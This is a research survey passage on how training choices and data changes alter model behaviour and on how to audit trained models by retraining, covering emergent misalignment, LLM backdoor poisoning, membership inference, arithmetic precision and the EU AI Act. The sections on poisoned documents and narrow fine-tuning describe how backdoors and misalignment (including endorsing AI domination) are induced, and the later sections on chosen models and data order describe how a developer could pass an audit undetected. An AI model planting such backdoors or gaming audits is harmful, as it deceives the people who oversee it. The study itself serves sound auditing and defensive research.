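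In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a series of model checkpoints with random rewards and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with all the numbers masked. With both methods, checkpoints began to benefit from complete information before they could benefit from reduced information. Because supervised fine-tuning involves no clipping, this suggests that what a model has already learned has an effect that doesn't depend on clipping. The comparison is only qualitative, because the researchers couldn't establish that the two methods had the same training budgets or evaluations.

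Rahman and colleagues tested the role of the starting model more directly. They trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model both with eight questions and with an answer key that was 70% wrong. A standard Llama model without this preparation had barely improved or had got worse. The same change to the questions or the answer key can therefore have very different effects on models with different earlier training.

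### Narrow fine-tuning sets and poisoned documents

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far beyond the task in its training examples. In 2025, researchers reported that a language model fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes endorsed extremist politics or AI domination of humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on narrow datasets about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from other areas, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their responses were misaligned.

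Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks. They fine-tuned models on harmful responses for one subject and one type of task, such as giving medical advice, with 4,100 training prompts for each combination. The misalignment spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. Fine-tuning on good responses for almost any one combination then removed most of the misalignment.

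These datasets are narrow, but they aren't small changes to the training data, because all of their several thousand responses were harmful. The experiments didn't test the effect of a handful of harmful responses among thousands of good ones. They do show that an audit of supervised fine-tuning can miss a change in behaviour if it tests only the subject of the altered examples.

Other researchers study poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to create a backdoor in every model, although the largest dataset was more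 than 40 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

If ordinary documents never contain the trigger, adding more of them may not dilute the effect, because they provide no evidence against the hidden behaviour. Ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't separate the two goals for the same reason. The share of altered data is then a poor guide to its effect. The result applies to documents that an attacker designed, not to random changes.

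### How far each method moves a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the same models on the same prompts by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. They used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct for maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, and another model for a simulated robot arm. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

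How much a model forgot depended on how far its responses on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to move a model less. Suppose the original model gives correct solution A half the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and a wrong solution 40% of the time. Removing the wrong solution and scaling up the rest gives 83% for A and 17% for B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that of all the ways to be always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, here 0.51. If the demonstrations contain only B, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards giving B every time, for a divergence of 2.30. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the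 forgetting results, but in the image task both directions predicted forgetting well.)

The source of the training text explains the difference. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only its own correct solutions, the result was much like GRPO's. In the image task, a model trained with supervision on data from a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot as little as the model that produced the data, and one trained on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model did even better. Learning from its own output can keep a model stable, as with the agents of Hussing and colleagues.

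Some changes in the training data affect supervised learning but not reinforcement learning. In one image task, the model had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Supervised models trained on two different sets of correct labels made different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Switching between these sets makes no difference to reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on whether the digit is even or odd. Similarly, rewriting a worked solution without changing its final answer changes the data for supervised fine-tuning but not for a method that checks only that answer.

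Staying close to the original model limits how much two runs can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, if a trained model's divergence from the original on a question is K, the probability of any answer has changed by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, each model's probability for an answer is within 10 percentage points of the original's, so two such models can differ by at most 20 points. This could still change the most likely answer to a borderline question, and a model that learns to exploit a faulty checker may end up much further from the original.

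Training on a model's own responses doesn't prevent harmful changes either. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad responses with an instruction that asked for them, a technique meant to stop the behaviour from spreading. When they later gave the model the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if the training responses had come from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they had come from another model. Using a model's own responses also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, a misaligned teacher model only scored text that a student model had written. The student still became misaligned, more strongly than under supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses.

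### Which method is more sensitive

These results don't show that reinforcement learning is generally more sensitive than supervised fine-tuning for language models. Average accuracy falls slowly as random errors in the rewards increase, and reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does. It is much more fragile when a small error in the rewards favours a mistake that the model already makes occasionally. Rewarding the mistake makes it more frequent, so it is rewarded more often and can become the model's usual behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feedback loop, but it can teach a model responses that it would almost never have produced by itself.

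A direct test would take one model and one set of questions, change a few answers in both the demonstrations and the answer key, and train by each method with many seeds. None of these studies does this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest on harmful data, with 6,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 6,000 prompts for reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. But the two methods didn't use identical prompts, and all the data were bad. One reinforcement learning run, on incorrect health advice, collapsed without ever earning high rewards or showing emergent misalignment, whereas supervised fine-tuning would have given the model the bad advice directly.

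Nearly all the evidence on wrong answers also consists of average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that rewarded models for agreeing with their own most common answer. Across three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose.

The choice of models may make reinforcement learning look more robust than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen tolerated wrong answers in maths and science better than Llama did.

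## What an audit of one trained model can establish

An auditor usually receives one trained copy of a model. For example, a bank might hand over the network that scored last year's loan applications, and the auditor can run it on as many applications as she likes. She can see what the network decides from these runs, but not how many of those decisions would change if the bank trained it again with another random seed or without a few of the old loans.

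### The model, the procedure and the person

An audit can examine the finished model, the procedure that produced it, or the decision about one person. These need different evidence:

| Object of the audit | Example of a claim | Evidence needed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | It refuses 38% of the test applicants | The model and the test files | Needs a new check |
| Training procedure | Two models trained this way disagree on 6% of applicants | Many models from the same procedure | Holds while the data, code and settings stay the same |
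| Decision about one person | 97% of models trained this way would approve her | Many models and her file | Holds under the same conditions |

Some findings about a single copy usually still hold after retraining. Average accuracy is one, since it hardly varied among the networks that Summers and Dinneen trained with one-bit changes. Faults that come from the training data often recur too, because the next model learns from the same data. If a classifier learned to look for rulers beside malignant lesions, a retrained one may well do the same, just as the CoinRun agents ran to the right with all ten seeds.

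Findings about particular people are much less likely to hold after retraining, since predictions from pairs of the same networks differed on more than 10% of images. Findings about small groups are also fragile, because a few changed decisions can noticeably shift the group's average.

If an applicant contests a bank's refusal, an auditor can check whether the bank's model really refused her by running it on her file, provided the bank has kept the model. To find out whether an equally good model would have approved her, the auditor has to train other models.

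### A retraining audit step by step

Suppose the auditor has the bank's training data, its code and enough computing time. A retraining audit could then go like this:

1. Fix the rules before training anything. The auditor writes down the cut-off, the test applicants, the groups to compare and the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the bank sets a new cut-off after each retraining, for instance to approve the top 60% of applicants, she fixes that rule instead of the number.
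2. Measure the seed baseline. She retrains on the unchanged data with many seeds, using the same hardware throughout, and calculates how often two of these models disagree.
3. Change the data by stated amounts. She might remove one loan, then 0.1% of the loans, then 1%, drawing several random sets of each size. She also removes loans that could plausibly disappear together, such as all those from one branch, and repeats the exercise with changed labels.
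4. Retrain on each altered dataset with many seeds. She takes the flip rate between models trained on the original data and models trained on the altered data, then subtracts the average of the two seed baselines. The remainder is the part that comes from the change in the data.
5. Report flips by person and by group. For each applicant, she gives the share of retrained models that contradict the decision the bank actually made. For each group, she counts changes from approval to refusal separately from changes in the other direction.

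An overall disagreement rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, two models that disagree on 6% of 10,000 applicants could disagree on 15% of the 1,000 applicants under 25 and 5% of the other 9,000.

Removing a single loan is the hardest test to carry out properly. Estimating its effect on a borderline applicant to within about one percentage point takes some 10,000 models, as calculated earlier. Estimating leave-one-out unfairness takes even more, because it is the largest such effect over all records. Removing more loans can have an effect that is easier to detect. If removing a whole branch's loans lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 55% to 45%, training about 200 models with those loans and 200 without them puts that change two standard errors from zero.

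### How many retrainings are enough

Suppose the bank approved an applicant and 20 independently retrained models approve her as well. If each new model had a probability f of refusing her, the chance of 20 approvals in a row would be (1 − f)²⁰. This drops to 5% when f is about 14%, so with 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only flip probabilities above 14%. For n retrainings without a flip, the limit is

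1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Retrainings without a flip | Flip probability still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation requires independent training runs, so 20 snapshots from one run don't count as 20 retrainings. If three of 59 models refuse the applicant, the best estimate of her flip probability is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%.

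These limits apply to one person chosen in advance. If 1,000 applicants each have a flip probability of 5%, about 49 of them will show no flip in 59 retrainings, and a list of apparently stable decisions will include them. To say with 95% confidence that nobody with a clean record among 10,000 applicants has a flip probability above 5%, the auditor needs 238 retrainings. (This divides the 5% chance of error equally among the 10,000 applicants.)

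Estimating the average flip rate takes far fewer models, because each pair of models provides 10,000 comparisons. An auditor with ten models can therefore describe the procedure fairly well but still know little about any one applicant whose ten results agree.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

A bank can afford to retrain a small network hundreds of times, but the developer of a large language model can't. In their 2023 study of training randomness, Ganesh and colleagues put the cost of training a model of similar quality to GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at about $450,000. At that price, training 59 copies would cost over $26 million.

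One way to reduce the number of training runs is to train each model on a different random subset of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did, and use the same runs to estimate the influence of every record.

A fairly small set of models can also reveal most of the conflicts if the training data vary as well as the seeds. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in which half the cases had random labels. An ideal set of models would split evenly on those cases. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying the seed and settings, but these trees showed far less conflict than the ideal set would. A set of only 200 trees came close to the ideal when each trained on its own sample of 800 examples, drawn with replacement from the 8,000.

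They also compared their method with a complete list of good trees, which can be made for small trees on simple data. For COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants are arrested again, 500 trained trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, and the complete list of over 2 million trees did so for 52%. Deep networks may need more models, and changing the seed alone can make them disagree far more than trees do.

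Ganesh and colleagues found that a network's fairness scores varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, even after accuracy had settled. They propose using this variation within a single training run as a stand-in for the variation between runs, which would take almost no extra computation to measure. But the evidence concerns group averages, so it doesn't show that a person whose result stays the same from pass to pass would get the same result from a new run.

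Retraining only the last layer of a network is also cheap, but it hides the influence of memorised examples, as Feldman and Zhang found.

### Fairness and privacy findings that change between runs

Ganesh and colleagues trained a small network to predict income from American census data, with 50 runs for each of three settings. They measured fairness by average odds, which averages the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicts a high income and the gap in how often it wrongly predicts one.

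The fairness gap varied widely between training runs, while overall performance changed much less. Changing only the order of the training data produced about as wide a range of gaps as changing both the order and the starting weights. Changing only the starting weights produced a much narrower range. The researchers traced the variation to under-represented groups, whose predictions changed more during training. An audit that measures the gap in only one trained model may therefore find it unusually small or large because of the data order.

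They also found that a specially chosen data order could change the accuracy for each group within a single pass through the training data, with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to make a model fairer or to pass an audit.

Privacy audits have a similar weakness. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that she took part in a study of people with a certain disease. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is one of the strongest. To run LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 models, each on about half of the data, so that each record was used to train exactly 128 of them. The attack compares a model's confidence on a record with the confidence of both groups, and flags the record as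 a member if the model's confidence fits the group trained on that record much better.

With a strict threshold, which flags hardly any non-members, repeated runs of the attack flagged very different records. Rankings of the records by risk were more stable, although the few records at the very top still changed from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier research on six attacks in which the overlap between runs (the records flagged in both divided by the records flagged in either) was below 0.4. Two lists of 100 records with that overlap share at most 57.

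The strict threshold was also unreliable. Jebreel and colleagues set it to flag one non-member in 100,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs, using models trained to avoid overfitting. It flagged about 33 in 100,000 on average, and the number varied enormously between models. If 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, an average of 67% of the flagged records would have been members.

A hospital can use such a test to compare the overall leakage of two training methods. In the same experiments, measures against overfitting cut the share of members that the attack detected from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But if one run doesn't flag a patient's record, the hospital still can't tell her that it is safe, because an attack can miss records that leak. Differential privacy, by contrast, gives a guarantee for every record.

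### The same weights with different arithmetic

A finished model's decisions can also change without retraining. Computers round numbers as they multiply and add, and the rounding varies with the hardware and software. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records, the cut-off and the audit code fixed and changed how the computer did the calculations. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions.

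For a language model with 4 billion parameters, the reference was 64-bit arithmetic. Standard 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the model's 204,204 decisions on any of three graphics processors. A faster setting called TF32, which rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both.

TF32 didn't change the result of any fairness test planned in advance. In a later check that weighted people to represent the population, one gap in selection rates rose from 4.999 to 5.01 percentage points, crossing the limit of 5. Serving the model with 8-bit numbers, a common way to cut costs, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

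The clearest change in a fairness result came from a language model with 24 billion parameters, which classified people as employed or not. The gap between the shares of men and women it selected fell from 5.67 percentage points with 32-bit arithmetic, which fails, to 4.17 with 8-bit arithmetic, which passes. But the 8-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit gap was 5.41, which fails. The 32-bit gap was also uncertain, with a sampling interval from 4.3 to 7.0. So this result doesn't show that 8-bit arithmetic makes the model fairer.

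The researchers chose the 5-point limit themselves. No setting changed a result under the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as possible evidence of discrimination. Retraining had a larger effect than coarser rounding alone. For a small network, a new training seed changed 6 of the 60 test results, while TF32, a number format with coarser rounding, changed none.

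Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor list the acceptable hardware, software and precision settings before scoring anyone. The auditor then runs the model at least twice under each setting and reports the range of every result separately from its sampling uncertainty. A developer who chose the settings could pick ones under which the model passes. The auditor would also need to repeat the audit after a change of hardware or precision, unless the model still gave the same decisions and test results on the audit records.

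More precise arithmetic can be expensive. On one type of processor, a million decisions by the smaller language model cost about $42 with 32-bit arithmetic and $10 with the less precise TF32. Many simple medical scores don't need the extra precision, because they add up small whole numbers, and all but the coarsest settings add those exactly.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Instead of only measuring disagreement, a hospital can use it to decide which cases a doctor should review. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, calculate a score for each case from an ensemble, a group of models whose predicted probabilities are averaged. With M models and S slightly altered copies v of the input x, the score is

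|average prediction for x − ½| − average of |f(x) − f(v)|

where f is the prediction of one model and the second average covers all the models and altered copies. The first term measures how far the ensemble is from the cut-off. The second measures how much the models' predictions change when the input changes slightly. A case with a low score goes to a person.

Suppose ten models give a scan an average probability of 0.80 of showing a tumour, and small alterations change their predictions by 0.12 on average. The score is (0.80 − 0.50) − 0.12 = 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so a doctor reviews the scan. If the average probability were 0.95 and the alterations still changed the predictions by 0.12, the score would be 0.33 and the ensemble would classify the scan without a doctor's review.

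Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on several tasks. In one, they fine-tuned 100 good versions of the language model BERT, using different seeds, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. They compared small ensembles of these models with an ensemble of all 100. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong answers went unchecked. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came by the time the ensemble had ten models.

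They chose the threshold so that the share of cases sent for review was at most the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points. The ensemble got about 17% of its answers wrong, so people might have to check nearly a third of the cases. Ten models also take about ten times as much computing as one. The calculation assumes the human reviewer is always right.

They prove that a small ensemble is likely to give nearly the same score as the full set of models, but the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. One term in the limit on the probability of failure is

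2 exp(−Mε²/(8s²))

where ε is the acceptable error in the score and s is the furthest that any model's prediction can be from the average. With ε = 0.01, the value they used in the experiments, and an assumed s of 0.05, this term is 1.2 even for 100 models. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit says nothing. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that ten models can be enough.

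These models differed only in their seeds, so they may all give the same diagnosis with high confidence even when it depends on a single scan in the training data. To detect this dependence, a hospital would have to train the models on different parts of its data, which could make each of them less accurate.

A simpler rule is to answer only when every model agrees. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, this made the answers more consistent for abdominal CT scans but not for breast ultrasounds. The rule can also leave many cases for people to decide. If each model has a 90% chance of approving an applicant, ten models all approve her only 35% of the time, so she would usually need a human decision.

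### Developers who choose a favourable model

Retraining audits rely on the deployed model being a typical product of its training procedure. But a developer with an interest in the outcome can train many good models and keep the one that best serves that interest. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines the extent to which developers could do this, using data on American home-equity credit, German credit and income, as well as the COMPAS dataset.

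For each dataset they trained between about 2,400 and 2,800 models, varying the type of model, the settings, the data processing and the seed. They then took the models whose prediction error, measured by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was at most 1% above that of a reference model. Finally, they counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision:

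| Dataset | People in the test set | Decisions a chosen model could reverse | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The extra checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities were realistic and whether groups received favourable decisions at similar rates. These checks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The percentages resemble the ambiguity of a set of models, so they show how many people could be targeted one at a time, but a single chosen model wouldn't reverse all of these decisions.

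A developer can also alter a finished model directly to reverse one person's decision, while leaving everyone else's score in the evaluation data unchanged. Chou and colleagues did this successfully for all but one of the people they considered. Whether an auditor can discover either kind of manipulation depends on what the developer has to disclose:

| The auditor receives | Directly altered model | Model chosen from many |
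|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the chance to test the model on any input | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| Also a search plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

The researchers made this table by reasoning about what each disclosure would reveal, assuming that developers don't lie outright. A developer registering a plan would also have to state how it will choose among the candidates, because a plan that permits 2,000 candidates and any choice among them would prevent very little.

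A retraining audit can expose some favourable choices. If the bank's procedure approves an applicant with 57 of 59 new seeds but the deployed model refuses her, her case deserves a closer look. The discrepancy alone proves nothing, because a few will occur by chance among thousands of applicants. If the bank chose unusual settings instead of an unusual seed, retraining with the same settings would reproduce the refusal. The auditor then needs to vary the settings within the range that a developer with no stake in the case might have used.

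Chou and colleagues also tested Reconcile, an algorithm for resolving disagreements between two models. It finds groups of people on whom the models disagree and uses known outcomes to correct the model that is further from the truth on average. On the home-equity data, when the second model was chosen to reverse the reference model's decision, both corrected models adopted the reversed decision in 6.5% of cases. When the second model was chosen at random, they did so in 1.1%. Part of that difference arises because a random model often already agrees with the reference model, so there is nothing to reverse.

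The researchers reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, covering uses such as credit scoring, hiring and decisions about bail. All these areas required some documentation, and most allowed a regulator or court to ask for the data or code. None required developers to register a plan in advance. Chou and colleagues recommend registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial. For models that change continually, they suggest keeping dated copies, so that a company has to defend a contested decision using the model that made it.

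### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including certain medical devices and systems that decide on access to essential services. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define the term. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that other parts of the Act require developers to report how well a system performs for individual people.

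They rely on two passages of the Act. The technical documentation for national authorities, described in Annex IV, is to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" on whom the developer intends the system to be used. The information for organisations that use the system, described in Article 13, is to include its performance regarding specific persons "when appropriate". They also point out that the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is broader than the share of correct predictions in a test set.

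Frohnapfel and colleagues propose measuring performance for one person with the conflict ratio, the share of equally good models that disagree with the majority. If 150 of 200 models approve an applicant and 50 refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5. Developers would supply a tool that calculates the ratio for new cases, and a bank or hospital would involve a human when it is high. They acknowledge that the last recommendation goes beyond what the Act currently requires of organisations that use a system.

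A developer could object that reporting accuracy by age or sex is enough, because both passages in the Act continue with "or groups of persons", which the paper's quotations omit. The words "when appropriate" also leave room for dispute, and Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the specific persons. They also doubt that a hospital could learn much about its own patients from results for the people the developer happened to test, which is why they want a tool that works for everyone.

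The conflict ratio also has weaknesses. It can be zero for an applicant whom every model misjudges, or when the outcome is nearly a coin toss. If thousands of similar borrowers repaid 53% of the time, good models may all predict repayment, although almost half of these borrowers default. The ratio also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which was right about 78% of the time on the employment data. Some of the conflict they found may therefore come from models that a careful developer would reject.

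Technical standards will probably settle much of this in practice, because a developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. European standards bodies were still writing them when the paper appeared. The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, and 2027 for some others, but an amendment has since postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

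### When disagreement between models is useful

Some researchers see a benefit in models that disagree, because varied outcomes can promote diversity. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite *Consistently arbitrary or arbitrarily consistent* (Gur-Arieh and Lee, 2025) for this point. This benefit matters most when many institutions make the same kind of decision.

Suppose five banks use models that each have a 30% chance of wrongly refusing a certain applicant. If all five buy the same trained model, she has a 30% chance of being refused everywhere. If they train independent models, that chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If every bank's model gave the same decision, she would be protected from arbitrary differences between banks, but a wrong refusal could leave her with nowhere else to apply.

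Using different models also makes it more likely that at least one bank will approve a borrower who can't repay. If each of the five models has a 30% chance of making this mistake and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 83%. The benefit to the first applicant also depends on independent errors. Different models may still make the same mistakes if banks train them on the same credit records, as the chest X-ray models of Lockfisch and colleagues mostly did.

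The argument is weaker when only one institution makes the decision, as for a defendant in court or a patient in an emergency. A loan applicant can try other banks, but that doesn't explain why this one refused her. A bank could also keep its own decisions stable by averaging many models, and decisions could still differ between banks that train on different data.

Frohnapfel and colleagues note that having many good models to choose from also lets a developer look for one that is simpler, easier to interpret or less discriminatory, without giving up accuracy. But the developer can use the same freedom to choose a model for its own benefit, so an auditor would want to know in advance what the developer is looking for.

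### Auditing a reinforcement learning policy

An offline agent trained on a hospital's log is the easiest reinforcement learning system to audit by retraining, because the log stays fixed and the auditor can vary the seed and the patients separately, as she would with loan records. Judging whether the retrained policies are equally good is harder. In the sepsis study by Sun and Tang, some survival estimates effectively depended on 26 to 50 hospital stays, so two policies with similar scores might differ greatly in quality.

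For an online agent, the auditor also needs the environment in which it learned. If she changes one early reward, the agent has to keep acting and collecting new data, because replaying the old data would leave out part of the effect. This is possible in a simulator. If an agent learned by treating real patients, nobody can repeat its training, and a simulation can show what might have happened only if the simulator is accurate. If the agent keeps learning after the audit, the version in use will soon differ from the one audited.

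The auditor must also define a flip more carefully. She can present all the retrained agents with the same situations and compare their actions, but this ignores that different actions lead to different situations. If two agents have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, the chance that they never differ over 100 steps is only 37%. She should therefore also let each agent act for whole episodes and compare the results, including rare failures that an average return would hide.

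A few retrainings can miss serious failures. In experiments by Tanaka and Mahmood, about 30% of the PPO runs on the pendulum task failed, so three runs would all succeed about a third of the time. Detecting rarer behaviour requires far more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one highly competent agent among 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that is the true rate, an auditor would need about 1,530 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This would take roughly 1,000 GPU hours in their simplified maze and about 61,000 in the original maze.

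Even with that many agents, an auditor couldn't tell which goals they had learned if the possible goals all led to the same behavior in the tests. In a game like CoinRun, the auditor therefore has to move the coin as well as change the seed.
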